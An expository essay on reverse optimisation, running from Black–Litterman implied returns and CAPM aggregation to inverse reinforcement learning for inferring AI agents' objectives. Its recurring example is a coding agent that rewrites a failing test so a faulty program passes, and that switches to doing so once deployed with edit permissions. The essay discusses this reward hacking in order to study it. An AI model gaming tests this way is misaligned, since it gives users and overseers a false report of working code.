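# Reverse optimisation from Black–Litterman to AI: inferring objectives from observed choices

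## Portfolios, agents and the problem of inferring an objective

Reverse optimisation is a method from finance for inferring an investor's beliefs from their holdings. An analyst assumes that the observed portfolio was the best one available and solves for the expected returns that would make it so. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman of Goldman Sachs built a model of portfolio choice on this step in 1990. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (He and Litterman, 1999) describes the model as widely applied in financial institutions.

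The method answers one case of a more general question. If we observe an agent's choice and assume it chose well, what must it have wanted or believed? Inverse optimisation is the mathematical approach to such questions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the version for agents that make many decisions in a row, including AI systems. Black and Litterman take the investor's goal as given and infer beliefs, whereas people who study AI agents usually infer the goal and take the beliefs as given. Both inferences reverse the forward problem of finding the best choice when the objective and constraints are known, so that problem has to come first.

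### Choosing a portfolio

*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) divides the investor's task into two stages. The investor first forms beliefs about how securities will perform, then chooses a portfolio based on those beliefs. The paper deals only with the second stage and leaves aside the "difficult question" of where the beliefs come from. Reverse optimisation starts from the chosen portfolio and infers the beliefs behind it.

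The investor's beliefs consist of expected excess returns, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ. An asset's expected excess return is the probability-weighted average of its possible returns, minus the rate on a risk-free asset such as a Treasury bill. Its variance is the average squared distance of the return from its own average. The square root of the variance, the volatility, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the return. The covariance of two assets is their correlation multiplied by both volatilities, so it is large when their returns vary widely and move together. Σ contains all the variances and covariances. The investor chooses the portfolio weights, w, which are the shares of wealth in each asset. A negative weight is a short position, which gains value when the asset falls. Wealth not held in the risky assets earns the risk-free rate.

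An investor who cared about expected return alone would put everything into the single asset with the highest one. Markowitz rejected that rule because real investors spread their money: diversification "is both observed and sensible". (This is already a small piece of inverse reasoning, from what people do to what they must care about.) Adding a dislike of variance repairs the rule, and the investor then maximises

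w′μ − (δ/2) w′Σw.

The first term is the portfolio's expected excess return, the sum of each asset's weight times its μ. In the second term, w′Σw is the portfolio's variance, and the risk aversion δ sets how much expected return the investor requires for bearing more of it. With two assets, the variance is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the assets' variances and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Conventions for the constant vary, and *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) uses a single parameter equal to δ/2.

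Suppose an investor can hold American shares, German shares and cash, and expects each stock market to beat cash by 7% a year. He and Litterman put annual volatility at 18.7% for the American market and 27.1% for the German market, with a correlation of 0.653, and they use δ = 2.5 for the world's average investor. The variances are then 0.0350 and 0.0734, and the covariance is 0.0331. Four possible portfolios score as follows.

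| American shares | German shares | Cash | Expected excess return | Penalty for risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.0% | 9.2% | −2.2% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 77% | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The last row shows the portfolio with the highest possible score (its weights add to 101 because of rounding). German shares have the same expected return as American shares but more risk, and the two markets mostly rise and fall together, so there is little reason to hold German shares. Sharpe (1990), in *Capital Asset Prices With and Without Negative Holdings*, treats a score of this kind as a certainty equivalent. In this example, a sure return of 2.8% above the risk-free rate would suit the investor as well as the risky portfolio.

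When no other constraint applies, the forward problem has a one-line solution, w = (1/δ)Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The weights are very sensitive to the investor's forecasts. Raising the forecast for Germany from 7% to 9.5%, with nothing else changed, raises the German weight from 4% to 27% and lowers the American weight from 77% to 54%. He and Litterman tried something similar with seven countries. They began with a 7% forecast for each, then raised Germany's by 2.5 points and lowered France's and Britain's by the same amount, and the formula gave a French weight of −94.8%. Few fund managers would act on that result, and even fewer can supply a careful forecast for every asset in the world, which the formula also requires. These two difficulties led Black and Litterman to look for a better starting point. Boyd and colleagues mention that solving the same formula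 for μ gives the implied returns of any portfolio.

To do this, an analyst needs a portfolio that can reasonably be regarded as well chosen. Black and Litterman use the market portfolio, which contains every risky asset, weighted by its share of their total market value. The case for regarding it as optimal comes from the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which Sharpe and John Lintner developed in the 1960s and for which Sharpe received a Nobel prize. Suppose that all investors maximise the objective above, agree about returns and covariances, and can borrow and lend freely at one risk-free rate. They then all want the same mix of risky assets, and a cautious investor differs from a bold one only in holding more cash alongside it. Somebody has to own every share, so this mix must be the market portfolio, and prices have to move until investors are content to hold it.

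These are strong assumptions, and the CAPM has not fit the data well. It ties each asset's expected return to its beta, the asset's covariance with the market divided by the market's variance. Fama and French (2004), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, sorted American shares into ten groups by beta and followed them from 1928 to 2003. The lowest-beta group returned 11.1% a year, compared with the 8.3% the model implied, and the highest-beta group returned 13.7%, compared with 16.8%. Such tests may not really test the CAPM, because the market portfolio in principle includes houses and people's earning power, while the usual stand-in is American shares. Black and Litterman need less from the CAPM than a test does, because they use it for a neutral reference point from which an investor may depart, but they still assume that the market portfolio is optimal.

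### Choosing a course of action

A portfolio in this model is a single choice, whereas an AI agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. The usual framework for modelling such a series is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, call by far the most popular model of an observed agent.

Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent a program that fails one test. The state, s, is the situation at a given moment: the program, the test file and the latest result. An action, a, is anything the agent can do there, such as changing the program, changing the test file or running the test. The transition function, T(s′|s,a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function, R(s,a), is a numerical score for situations and actions. In chess, to borrow an example from Rawat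 and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it would be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11% a step. Finally, a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected total

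R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

and the forward problem is to find the policy with the highest value. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding it by trial and error.

Suppose the coding agent can either repair the program, which takes three steps and works 80% of the time, or rewrite the test so the faulty program passes, which takes one step and always works. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the reward is 1 for a passing test, repair is worth 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58, and rewriting the test is worth 0.9, so the best policy is to rewrite the test. If the reward is 1 for a working program, repair is still worth about 0.58, but rewriting the test is worth nothing.

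IRL takes the states, the actions, the transition function and the agent's behaviour as given and infers the reward function, R. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), described the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Much of the field aims to train machines for tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as merging into motorway traffic. Arora and Doshi point out that a score for matching the speed of the car ahead does not account for keeping a safe distance from the car behind. Engineers instead record skilled humans, infer what they were optimising, and train a machine on the result. Ng and Russell also saw IRL as a way to find out what an existing natural system is optimising. Inferring an AI system's objective from its actions is closer to this second use, with the machine being observed instead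 of the human expert.

The reward function R that an observer infers need not match the score that developers used to train the agent, and the agent need not contain anything like a written copy of R. Markowitz treated beliefs the same way, saying that investors act "as if" they had probabilities in mind, roughly and on matters they have thought about. An inferred reward function likewise describes the aim of the agent's behaviour, and we test it by checking whether it predicts what the agent does next.

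### Why anyone wants the objective

It may seem simpler to keep a record of behaviour and forget about objectives. For the coding agent, suppose that during training the test file was read-only. Rewriting the test was then impossible, and both reward functions lead to the same policy: repair the program. Ten thousand logged sessions would show ten thousand attempts at repair. Then a customer installs the agent with permission to edit every file. An agent that pursues working programs carries on as before, and one that pursues passing tests starts rewriting them. Somebody who knew the objective could have predicted which, and somebody who had only the log could not. (The log would not have revealed the objective either, a difficulty that any method of inference from behaviour has to face.)

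*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that AI motivations that produce very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The idea predates the worry about AI. Ng and Russell, in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. A policy lists responses to particular circumstances, so a modest change in those circumstances can make it useless, while the reward function may still apply.

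Economists have the same reason for estimating preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so past purchases gave almost no evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. The economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they value, then computed how people with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other rates. If the tax had gone up and down often enough, a plain statistical summary of past behaviour might have worked. Such a summary might also work for an AI system that will only face situations like those in its logs. Inferring the objective becomes worthwhile when the situations that matter most are ones nobody has yet seen or would want to stage as a test.

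### Choosing badly

All of this assumes that the agent chose well. Behaviour is suboptimal when another available choice would have served the agent's own objective better. A coding agent whose objective is to pass tests therefore behaves optimally when it rewrites the test file, even though its owner would consider that bad behaviour. In the portfolio example, the investor who holds 60% American and 40% German shares gives up about 0.8 of a percentage point a year against the best portfolio. The one who holds only American shares gives up less than 0.2, a loss many people would never notice.

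Errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters for inference. Random errors have no steady direction. An investor aiming for 4% in German shares may have 1% one month and 7% the next, because orders fill late and prices move. An analyst who averages over enough months recovers something close to the 4%. But not everything that looks random is an error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually suppose the agent sees things the observer does not. Its choices may then be optimal given all it knows and still look random to the observer. A coding agent that seems to repair some programs and abandon others at random may be following an instruction that is missing from the log.

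Systematic errors go in the same direction whenever the circumstances recur. For example, a German investor might expect a 7% return from both American and German shares but, out of attachment to home, keep 54% in American shares and 27% in German ones. Those weights would be optimal for someone who expected 9.5% from German shares, so an analyst who assumes optimality will attribute that forecast to the investor. More months of data will not correct the mistake, because the weights are the same every month.

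Most IRL methods allow for only random error, if any. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term "behavioural model" for the observer's assumption about how an agent's objective produces its behaviour. They note that the three standard models all in effect treat the agent as optimal apart from noise. Their more realistic candidates include prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is strongest for the nearest delays. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer €110 in 31 days to €100 in 30 days, but 30 days later choose €100 immediately over €110 the next day. No constant discount rate fits both choices, so an observer who assumes a constant rate must attribute the reversal to noise or to a change in what the person wants.

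## How market weights are turned into implied returns

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman wanted fund managers to use Markowitz's formula, but few did. In *Global Portfolio Optimization* (1992), Black and Litterman blamed much of this on the models, which were difficult to use and tended to produce "badly behaved" portfolios.

Mean-variance optimisation can produce extreme weights even when the investor has no view on which markets will do better. In the seven-country example from He and Litterman, forecasting a 7% return for every country leads to weights of 71.4% for Australia and −33.5% for Germany. Australia has the least volatile of the seven markets and Germany the most volatile, so when their expected returns are equal, the optimiser buys Australian shares and sells German shares short.

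When the German forecast is 5 percentage points above the French one, the French weight is −94.8% because the two markets move closely together. Their returns have a correlation of 0.861, so an investor who buys German shares and shorts an equal amount of French ones cancels most of the ups and downs. The pair's volatility is only 13.9%, a variance of 0.0192. With a risk aversion δ of 2.5, and ignoring the other countries, the best size for a bet expected to earn 5% a year is 0.05/(2.5 × 0.0192), or 104% of the investor's wealth. The formula gives the right size if the 5% is correct, but nobody knows expected returns that precisely.

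Past returns are little help in forecasting future ones. Even after fifty years of data, the average return of a market with a volatility of 18.7%, the American figure, has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is as large as the 2.5-point shifts that produced the French result. Chen, Da and Schaumburg (2015), in *Implementing Black-Litterman using an Equivalent Formula and Equity Analyst Target Prices*, note that historical averages also lead to extreme positions. Black and Litterman therefore chose a sensible portfolio first, then worked out a starting set of forecasts that would lead to that portfolio if the investor left them unchanged.

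### Solving for the returns

Suppose an investor holds the best portfolio of two risky assets and cash, and considers moving a small fraction h of wealth from cash into asset 1. The move raises the portfolio's expected excess return by hμ₁. It also changes the variance, w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂, by about 2h(w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₁₂). The objective subtracts δ/2 for each unit of variance, so the penalty for risk changes by about hδ(w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₁₂).

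If the gain were larger than the extra penalty, the investor should buy more of asset 1, and if it were smaller, the investor should sell some. Neither can be true of the best portfolio, so the two are equal:

μ₁ = δ(w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₁₂).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of asset 1 with the whole portfolio. The same condition holds for every asset, however many there are. In matrix notation, these conditions are μ = δΣw, which economists call the first-order condition.

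An investor who knows the returns and wants the weights has to solve it for w, which gives the forward formula, w = (δΣ)⁻¹μ. An analyst who knows the weights and wants the returns can read them off directly:

**Π = δΣw.**

Basic reverse optimisation uses the first-order condition to infer returns from observed weights. This condition is enough to identify the best portfolio because the penalty for risk grows at an increasing rate in every direction, provided no mix of the risky assets is itself free of risk. For a given risk aversion δ and covariance matrix Σ, exactly one set of returns makes the observed weights optimal.

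The reverse calculation is also much less sensitive to its inputs than the forward one. The forward formula inverts Σ, which means dividing by the variance of every combination of assets. When a combination has very little variance, such as German shares minus French ones, a small error in the forecasts becomes a large error in the weights. The reverse formula multiplies by that variance, so a small change in the weights changes the implied returns only slightly. If the investor moves 1% of their wealth from cash into German shares, the implied German return rises by 0.18 percentage points and the American one by 0.08. In the earlier two-market example, a 2.5-point change in one forecast moved the German weight by 23 points.

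Sharpe (1974), in *Imputing Expected Security Returns from Portfolio Composition*, described this inversion sixteen years before Black and Litterman's model appeared. Investors' portfolios differ partly because their expectations differ, but most investors never state their predictions and those who do tend to keep them secret, so an outsider has to infer them from the holdings. In a passage quoted in Portfolio Optimizer's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Practice*, Sharpe suggested that a fund could calculate the expected returns implied by its own holdings and show them to its analysts. Where the analysts disagreed with the numbers, the fund would have a reason to trade, and it could then repeat the exercise on the new portfolio. Black and Litterman applied the formula to the combined holdings of all investors, which make up the market portfolio.

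### The seven countries

He and Litterman calculate implied returns for their seven stock markets with δ = 2.5. The last two columns of the table below break down the American and German implied returns by holding, in percentage points.

| Market | Volatility | Market weight | Implied return | Part of US return | Part of German return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16.0% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
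| Canada | 20.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| France | 24.8% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Germany | 27.1% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Japan | 21.0% | 11.6% | 4.3% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 20.0% | 12.4% | 6.8% | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| United States | 18.7% | 61.5% | 7.6% | 5.38 | 5.09 |
| Total | | 100% | | 7.56 | 9.03 |

Each part is a weight multiplied by a covariance and by δ. For the American market's own part, the covariance is just its variance, so the sum is 0.615 × 0.187² × 2.5 = 0.0538, or 5.38 points. For Germany's part of the American return, it is 0.055 × 0.653 × 0.271 × 0.187 × 2.5 = 0.0046, where 0.653 is the correlation between the two markets. Adding up the column gives 7.56%, which He and Litterman round to 7.6%. (The parts add to 7.57 because of rounding.)

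The American market is eleven times the size of the German one but has a lower implied return. An asset's implied return depends on its covariance with the portfolio, which measures how much risk a little more of the asset would add. This covariance is 0.0361 for Germany and 0.0302 for the United States. More than half of Germany's implied return comes from its covariance with American shares, which make up most of the portfolio. German shares are volatile and tend to fall when American shares fall, so an investor needs a high expected return to hold even 5.5% of the portfolio in them.

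Japan has more than twice Germany's weight but less than half its implied return. Japan's correlation with the American market is only 0.306, so it diversifies the portfolio. The two countries each account for about 7% of the market portfolio's variance, because Japan's larger weight offsets its smaller covariance with the portfolio. A larger weight still raises an asset's implied return, because it adds more of the asset's own variance to that covariance. Own variance accounts for about one percentage point of Germany's 9.0% implied return and 5.4 points of America's 7.6%.

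The table also shows why the equal forecasts went wrong. A forecast of 7% for every country is 3.1 points above the implied return for Australia and 2 points below the one for Germany. An investor who enters it has unintentionally taken a strong view on both countries.

When the implied returns are used as forecasts, the forward formula must give back the market weights. Kolm, Ritter and Simonian (2021), in *Black-Litterman and Beyond*, express this as the principle that an investor with no views and no constraints should hold the market. But the formula is still sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. He and Litterman edited the implied returns by hand to give Germany a 5% lead over France and Britain. Germany already had a lead of a little under two points, so the edit was small, and it changed only the three European forecasts. Yet the formula cut the Australian and Canadian weights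 and raised the Japanese and American ones, although the investor had no opinion about any of those countries. The rest of the Black–Litterman model is meant to blend such views with Π while disrupting the weights less.

### Setting the risk aversion

The weights and the covariance matrix determine the implied returns only up to a scale factor. Doubling δ doubles every implied return and leaves their ratios unchanged. In He and Litterman's example, Germany's implied return is 1.19 times America's whatever the value of δ. The investment firm Two Sigma, quoted by Portfolio Optimizer, says the method can show that investors expect twice as high a return from one asset as from another, but not whether those returns are 2% and 1% or 20% and 10%.

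An analyst therefore has to bring in one number from outside. The usual choice is the expected excess return on the market as a whole. Multiplying both sides of Π = δΣw by the weights gives w′Π = δw′Σw, so the market's expected excess return equals δ times its variance, and

δ = (expected excess return on the market) / (variance of the market).

The seven-country portfolio has a volatility of 16.9% and a variance of 0.0285, so using a δ of 2.5 means assuming that the world's shares will beat cash by 7.1% a year. An analyst who expects 5% would use a δ of 1.75, which lowers the American implied return to 5.3% and the German one to 6.3%.

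Some analysts instead get δ by dividing the Sharpe ratio, which is expected excess return divided by volatility, by volatility again. Portfolio Optimizer reports that published values for the ratio run from about 0.2 to 1.0. For the seven-country portfolio, that range gives a δ between 1.2 and 5.9 and an American implied return between 3.6% and 17.9%. Others choose δ so that the implied return on one familiar asset matches a forecast they trust. These methods can give different values of δ, so the choice between them matters to anyone who uses the actual size of the returns in Π as well as their relative sizes.

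The risk-aversion coefficient also depends on how a paper writes the objective, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. He and Litterman use 2.5. Dimitris Bertsimas and co-authors, who treat the Black–Litterman model as a case of inverse optimisation, use 1.25, but their first-order condition, μ = 2 × 1.25 × Σw, includes a factor of 2, so the implied returns are identical.

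One outside number is enough only because the investor can hold cash. A fund that must be fully invested in risky assets satisfies its optimality condition when μ = δΣw + γ, where γ is the same constant for every asset. Adding a percentage point to every expected return would not change its holdings, because it has no cash to move into those assets. An analyst can therefore use the holdings to infer differences between expected returns but not their general level, and needs a second outside number to set γ.

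### Why the market portfolio

The formula produces implied returns for any portfolio, even a badly chosen one. The argument for using the market portfolio is that prices adjust until investors are willing to hold every existing share.

Suppose investors expect a share to be worth €110 in a year and the risk-free rate is 3%. At a price of €100, the expected excess return is 7%. If investors want more shares than exist, they bid up the price. At €102, they still expect the share to be worth €110, but the expected excess return is down to 4.8%, so some buyers drop out. The price settles, or the market "clears", when investors want to own exactly the shares that exist. The portfolios they choose then add up to the market portfolio.

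The CAPM unrealistically assumes that all investors have the same beliefs. Lintner (1969), in *The Aggregation of Investor's Diverse Judgments and Preferences*, worked out what the market portfolio reflects when investors disagree. Idzorek, Kaplan and Ibbotson (2019), in *The PAPM with Heterogeneous Preferences and Expectations*, give a short version of the derivation for investors who agree about the covariance matrix but differ about expected returns.

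Let investor 1 have a share W₁ of total wealth, risk aversion δ₁ and beliefs μ₁ (now the whole list of expected returns, one for each asset). By the forward formula, this investor chooses the portfolio w₁ = (1/δ₁)Σ⁻¹μ₁. Investor 2 does the same with W₂, δ₂ and μ₂, and so on. The market portfolio is the average of all these portfolios, weighted by wealth:

w = W₁w₁ + W₂w₂ + … = Σ⁻¹[(W₁/δ₁)μ₁ + (W₂/δ₂)μ₂ + …].

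Now define the market's risk aversion, δ, by 1/δ = W₁/δ₁ + W₂/δ₂ + …, and multiply both sides by δΣ. The left side becomes δΣw, which is Π, so

Π = [(W₁/δ₁)μ₁ + (W₂/δ₂)μ₂ + …] / [W₁/δ₁ + W₂/δ₂ + …].

The implied returns are an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by each investor's wealth divided by their risk aversion. Sharpe's Nobel lecture calls this ratio the investor's influence. Richer and less risk-averse investors have more influence because they bet more money on the same opinion.

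In a market of two equally rich investors, the bold one has a risk aversion of 2 and expects 6% from German shares, while the cautious one has a risk aversion of 6 and expects 10%. The bold investor has three times the influence of the cautious one, so the implied return is 7%, below the 8% simple average of their beliefs. The market's risk aversion is 3, also closer to the bold investor's. Neither investor expects 7% or holds the market portfolio, but an investor with these weighted-average beliefs and a risk aversion of 3 would choose exactly that portfolio.

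This result makes the assumption of optimality easier to defend. It requires only that each investor chose well by their own judgement and that prices adjusted until the market cleared. Nobody needs to have surveyed the world's assets and picked the market portfolio. The result also holds when some investors never form a forecast. Someone who buys an index fund holds the market portfolio by default, so the formula assigns them the belief Π. Including them doesn't change the average, so Π is still the average belief of everyone else.

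The derivation does need investors to share one covariance matrix. Chiarella, Dieci and He (2006), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Beliefs and Asset Pricing Theory*, drop that condition and show that there is still a "consensus belief", a single set of expectations and covariances that would produce the same prices if every investor held it. Each investor's influence on the consensus then depends on the inverse of their own covariance matrix rather than on a single number, so investors who think an asset is risky have less influence on its expected return, and opinions about French shares can affect the consensus on German ones. To calculate Π, the analyst would also need the consensus covariance matrix, which may not match any individual investor's. A later section covers what happens when the analyst's Σ is wrong.

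The derivation also needs investors to be free to take short positions, which many are not. Without that freedom, a holding of zero is ambiguous. Suppose an investor holds the seven-country portfolio with cash in place of the German shares. The formula gives an implied German return of 8.0%. If the investor could have sold German shares short, they expected 8.0%. If not, they may have expected 8.0% or anything lower, including a loss, so the formula gives only an upper limit. In his lecture, Sharpe considers the extreme case in which nobody can take short positions. He finds that the market portfolio may then fail to be optimal for anyone, even if all investors agree about returns and risks. He adds that the effect on the market portfolio may be small, because when investors agree about returns it depends on how much the wealthiest of them differ in their tolerance for risk.

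He and Litterman's seven stock markets are also only a stand-in for the market portfolio. The market-clearing argument applies to the portfolio of all assets, which nobody can observe. Portfolio Optimizer describes work by David Ardia and Kris Boudt, who tried several simple alternatives to market weights, such as equal weights, and found that some gave slightly more accurate forecasts.

### When the average belief is wrong

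The aggregation result shows that Π equals the returns investors expect on average. The accuracy of that average depends on how their errors are related.

Π can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts it averages. Suppose each investor's forecast for German shares has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If all investors have equal influence and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in Π is 10 divided by the square root of the number of investors, which is 1 point with a hundred investors and 0.1 with ten thousand.

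Investors read the same news and remember the same crashes, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the errors of any two investors have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the error in Π cannot fall below 5 points, however many investors there are. Errors also cancel less when some investors have more influence than others. If a group with a fifth of the total influence is 10 points too optimistic, it raises Π by 2 points on its own.

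Idzorek and colleagues built an artificial market to show the effect of a shared error. It has six investors and six assets whose true expected values are known. Five of the investors underestimate an asset called C. At the market price, C's true expected return is 14.5%, but these five believe it is 9.1%. The sixth investor estimates it correctly and buys a lot of C. But this investor has only 22% of the influence, so the market's average belief is 10.3%, much closer to the mistaken estimate than to the true return.

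Fama and French (2005), in *Disagreement, Tastes, and Asset Prices*, argue that well-informed investors will not trade enough to eliminate such errors. Suppose misinformed investors hold too many shares in fast-growing companies because they expect good times to last. Informed investors must then hold too few, since all the shares must belong to someone. This leaves them with a lopsided, risky portfolio, which they will accept only if they expect extra return for it. That return comes from the mispricing, so some mispricing remains until the misinformed change their minds. Fama and French conclude that disagreement would leave prices unaffected only if beliefs were right on average in a quite specific way, which they think is unlikely except as an approximation.

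The approximation may be fairly close. Fama and French point out that very few professional fund managers reliably beat the market, even before fees. If Π contained large errors that a careful person could spot, more managers should have beaten the market. Their failure suggests that an ordinary investor will have trouble improving on Π, which is most of what Black and Litterman needed from a starting point. It does not show that Π is accurate, because no manager gains an advantage from an error that all investors share.

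Tastes cause a different problem, which would remain even if everybody's forecasts were perfect. People hold their employer's shares out of loyalty, or avoid tobacco companies on principle. In Idzorek and colleagues' market, one of the six investors likes a feature of another asset, E, for its own sake and buys more of the asset than its return would justify. All six correctly expect E to return 9.7%. An analyst who applied Π = δΣw to this market, with the right δ and Σ, and added back the risk-free rate would get about 10.3%. The difference, 0.7 points before rounding, is the investor's liking for E, weighted by their influence. Reverse optimisation assumes that investors care only about return and variance, so anything else they want shows up in Π as a belief about returns.

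## The same inversion applied to an agent's actions

An investor's liking for a share is counted as expected return in Π because expected returns are the only unknown in the calculation. Inverse optimisation more generally lets the analyst choose which parts of the forward problem to treat as unknown. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes it as taking decisions and finding an objective, constraints or both that make those decisions optimal or nearly so. Usually many objectives fit the decisions, and the paper uses the term "inverse-feasible set" for all those that fit exactly. When the decision is an agent's policy and the unknown is its reward function, this set is called the feasible reward set, and the larger it is, the less an observer has learned.

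### Conditions for an optimum

The earliest work on inverse optimisation required the observed decision to be at least as good as every alternative. Comparing them one by one is practical for a handful of routes through a road network, but not for portfolios, because there are infinitely many. General optimality conditions avoid the comparison.

Suppose the forward problem is to make f(x) as large as possible while g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on stay at or below zero. Suppose also that f is concave (its gains never accelerate as x moves in a straight line), that the limits are convex, and that some x satisfies all of them with room to spare. Then a permitted x is optimal exactly when there are multipliers λ₁, λ₂, …, none of them negative, with

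∇f(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + λ₂∇g₂(x) + … and λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f, one for each component of x. The slope equation means that any small change that would improve f would also break a limit. The condition λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 removes every limit with slack, since such a limit doesn't restrict the decision-maker's choice. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. In the forward problem, we know f and the limits and solve for x. In the inverse problem, we put the observed x into the same equations and solve for whatever we don't know about f or the limits.

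In 2012, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Ioannis Paschalidis treated Markowitz's problem this way. Their investor maximises the expected return on the whole portfolio, cash included, without letting its variance exceed a limit L². The conditions become

μ = 2λΣw and λ(w′Σw − L²) = 0.

Setting δ = 2λ turns the left-hand equation into Π = δΣw. Risk aversion, δ, is then twice λ, the multiplier on a risk limit, so an investor under a tight limit behaves like one who strongly dislikes variance.

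Many different sets of beliefs satisfy the conditions. In the seven-country example, the investor's problem has 38 unknowns, which are seven expected returns, 28 variances and covariances, a risk-free rate, a risk limit and the multiplier. There are only eight equations, one for each country and one for the risk limit, so 30 numbers remain free. Black and Litterman supply these 30 by fixing the 28 entries of Σ, the risk-free rate and δ. The seven expected returns then have only one solution, and the risk limit must equal the portfolio's volatility of 16.9%.

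Other choices of the 30 numbers can imply very different expected returns. An investor who expects all seven markets to beat cash by 7% would hold extreme weights under the covariances used by He and Litterman. But suppose this investor believes that every pair of markets has a covariance of 0.0276, and that each market's variance is 0.0276 plus 0.0004 divided by its market weight. Volatility then runs from 16.8% for the United States to 22.9% for Australia. Each market's covariance with the market portfolio is 0.028, and multiplying that by a risk aversion of 2.5 gives 7%, so the investor holds exactly the market weights. Somebody who saw only the holdings could not tell whether the investor expected 9.0% from Germany and 3.9% from Australia or 7% from both. Black and Litterman's choice of what to fix is still sensible, because past returns are a much better guide to covariances than to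 average returns.

### What constraints hide

Each constraint on the investor adds a multiplier to the equations, and the observer does not see the multipliers. For a fully invested fund, the multiplier is the unknown constant in every expected return. A ban on short sales matters only for assets that the investor does not hold, where the condition is

μᵢ = δ(Σw)ᵢ − λᵢ,

where (Σw)ᵢ is the asset's covariance with the portfolio. Since λᵢ could be zero or any positive number, δ(Σw)ᵢ is only an upper limit, as it was for German shares.

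A cap on a holding has the opposite effect. Suppose an investor in the two-market example may put at most 50% in American shares and holds the full 50%, with 20% in German shares and the rest in cash. The formula gives 7.8% for Germany, and that figure is exact. It gives 6.0% for the United States, but this is a minimum, because an investor who expected 12% would also have stopped at the cap.

### Choosing among actions

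An agent's policy resembles the portfolio of a fund that must be fully invested and cannot sell short. The probabilities of its actions must add to one, and none can be negative. Suppose the coding agent with a failing test makes a single choice among three actions, each with a reward r(a). An agent that cared only about expected reward would always take the best action. The most common counterpart to Markowitz's penalty for variance is a bonus for randomness, so that the agent maximises

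Σₐ π(a)r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

The sum in the second term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the policy. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much reward the agent gives up to be more random. Few people think agents enjoy randomness, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer one reason to use the model anyway: someone who makes mistakes will avoid plans that depend on getting everything right. For example, a traveller who makes mistakes may take a direct train even when a route with several connections would be slightly faster.

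The inversion works as it did for portfolios. Raising the probability of action a slightly adds r(a) to the expected reward and changes the entropy by −log π(a) − 1. At the optimum, r(a) − α log π(a) − α must have the same value for every action, or the agent could gain by shifting probability from one to another. Therefore

**r(a) = α log π(a) + constant,**

which corresponds to Π = δΣw. Solving it the other way gives the forward formula, in which π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

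Suppose the coding agent repairs the program in 70% of sessions, rewrites the test in 20% and asks the user for help in 10%. The logarithm of 0.7/0.2 is 1.25, so repairing is worth 1.25α more to the agent than rewriting the test. By the same calculation, it is worth 1.95α more than asking for help. The temperature α sets the scale of these differences, as δ does for returns. The unknown constant comes from the requirement that probabilities add to one, and it means the observer can't tell whether the agent likes all three options or dislikes all three. The rule against negative probabilities doesn't affect the result, because every action has a positive probability under this model.

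Estimation errors can badly distort the inferred rewards of rare actions, which matter most to anyone worried about an agent that very occasionally does something terrible. A small change in a portfolio's weights hardly moves the implied returns, but an action's inferred reward depends on the logarithm of its probability, which changes quickly near zero. If the true probability of an action is 0.1% and the observer's estimate is 1%, the inferred reward is too high by 2.3α, which is more than the gap between the rewards for repairing the program and asking for help. In a thousand logged sessions, there is a 37% chance that an action with a probability of 0.1% never appears, and the formula then gives it a reward of minus infinity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward.

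### An agent that never errs

When the temperature is zero, the entropy term disappears and the objective is linear in the probabilities. If the agent always repairs the program, we can infer only that repair has at least as high a reward as any other available action. If there are three actions and we have no reason beforehand to favour any of them, this rules out two thirds of the possible reward functions, and seeing the agent repeat the choice rules out no more.

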